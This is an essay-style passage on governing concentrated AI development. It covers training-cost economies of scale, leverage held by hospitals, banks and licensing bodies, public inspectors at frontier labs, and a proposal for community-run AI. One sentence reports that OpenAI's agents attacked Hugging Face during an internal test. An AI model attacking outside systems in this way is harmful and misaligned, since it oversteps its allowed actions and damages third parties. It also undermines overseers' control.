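Even a well-designed federal order could leave the makers of AI largely unchecked. A handful of companies produce the most powerful models, and a hospital or bank that governs its own use of AI cannot see how those companies make them. This objection comes from the Cosmos Institute essay that describes Valencia's water tribunal. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, attributes the essay to Alex Chalmers. Chalmers defends polycentric governance, but he writes that "no quantity of nested enterprises" can resolve the concentration of production. He finds an older version of the argument in Marx, who told the anarchist Proudhon that new owners cannot decentralise production if the process itself requires centralisation.

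High training costs limit how many AI developers the market can support. Developers pay large and growing fixed costs for training before they sell anything. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* identifies these costs as an important source of economies of scale. If a competitive model costs $5 billion to train and the whole market can cover $20 billion of such costs, it can support at most four developers. If the cost per model doubles, it can support at most two.

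Chalmers looks to the institutions that use AI for an answer. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on a tool its members think unsafe, an insurer can charge those practices more, and a public purchaser can decline to buy the tool. Developers would then have to satisfy many demanding institutions, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. He still leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to states, acting together where necessary.

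One reader replied on the Cosmos Institute's site that such bodies push back only when their members can survive refusing. If a doctor loses referrals by refusing, the licensing body will pass on the developers' demands instead of resisting them. Another reader worried about the opposite problem, that professionals would call a technology unsafe because it threatened their jobs.

Customers also cannot refuse a system that is never offered to them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when hospitals had no product to reject. Large customers could influence development before release by requiring evidence about training as a condition of purchase. If banks and hospitals provide 30% of a developer's revenue and insist that outside evaluators examine its training runs, the developer must accept the evaluators or risk losing those sales. But this works only while at least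 one adequate supplier agrees, because otherwise a hospital must choose between using unexamined AI and using none.

A public authority does not face that choice, and its work is easier because there are few frontier developers. It could place inspectors inside five developers, as METR has placed staff inside Anthropic, but not inside thousands of lenders. The case for shared minimum rules with public enforcement is therefore strongest for frontier development.

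Stanger would instead have libraries and other local institutions run AI systems under their own rules, giving people an alternative to the large companies. She estimates that the full network would cost $50 to $75 billion over five years, a small fraction of what the industry spends. Chalmers doubts that community-run systems will ever match the capabilities of the companies' systems. If they did, inspectors would have to watch many more developers, any of which could release a dangerous model.
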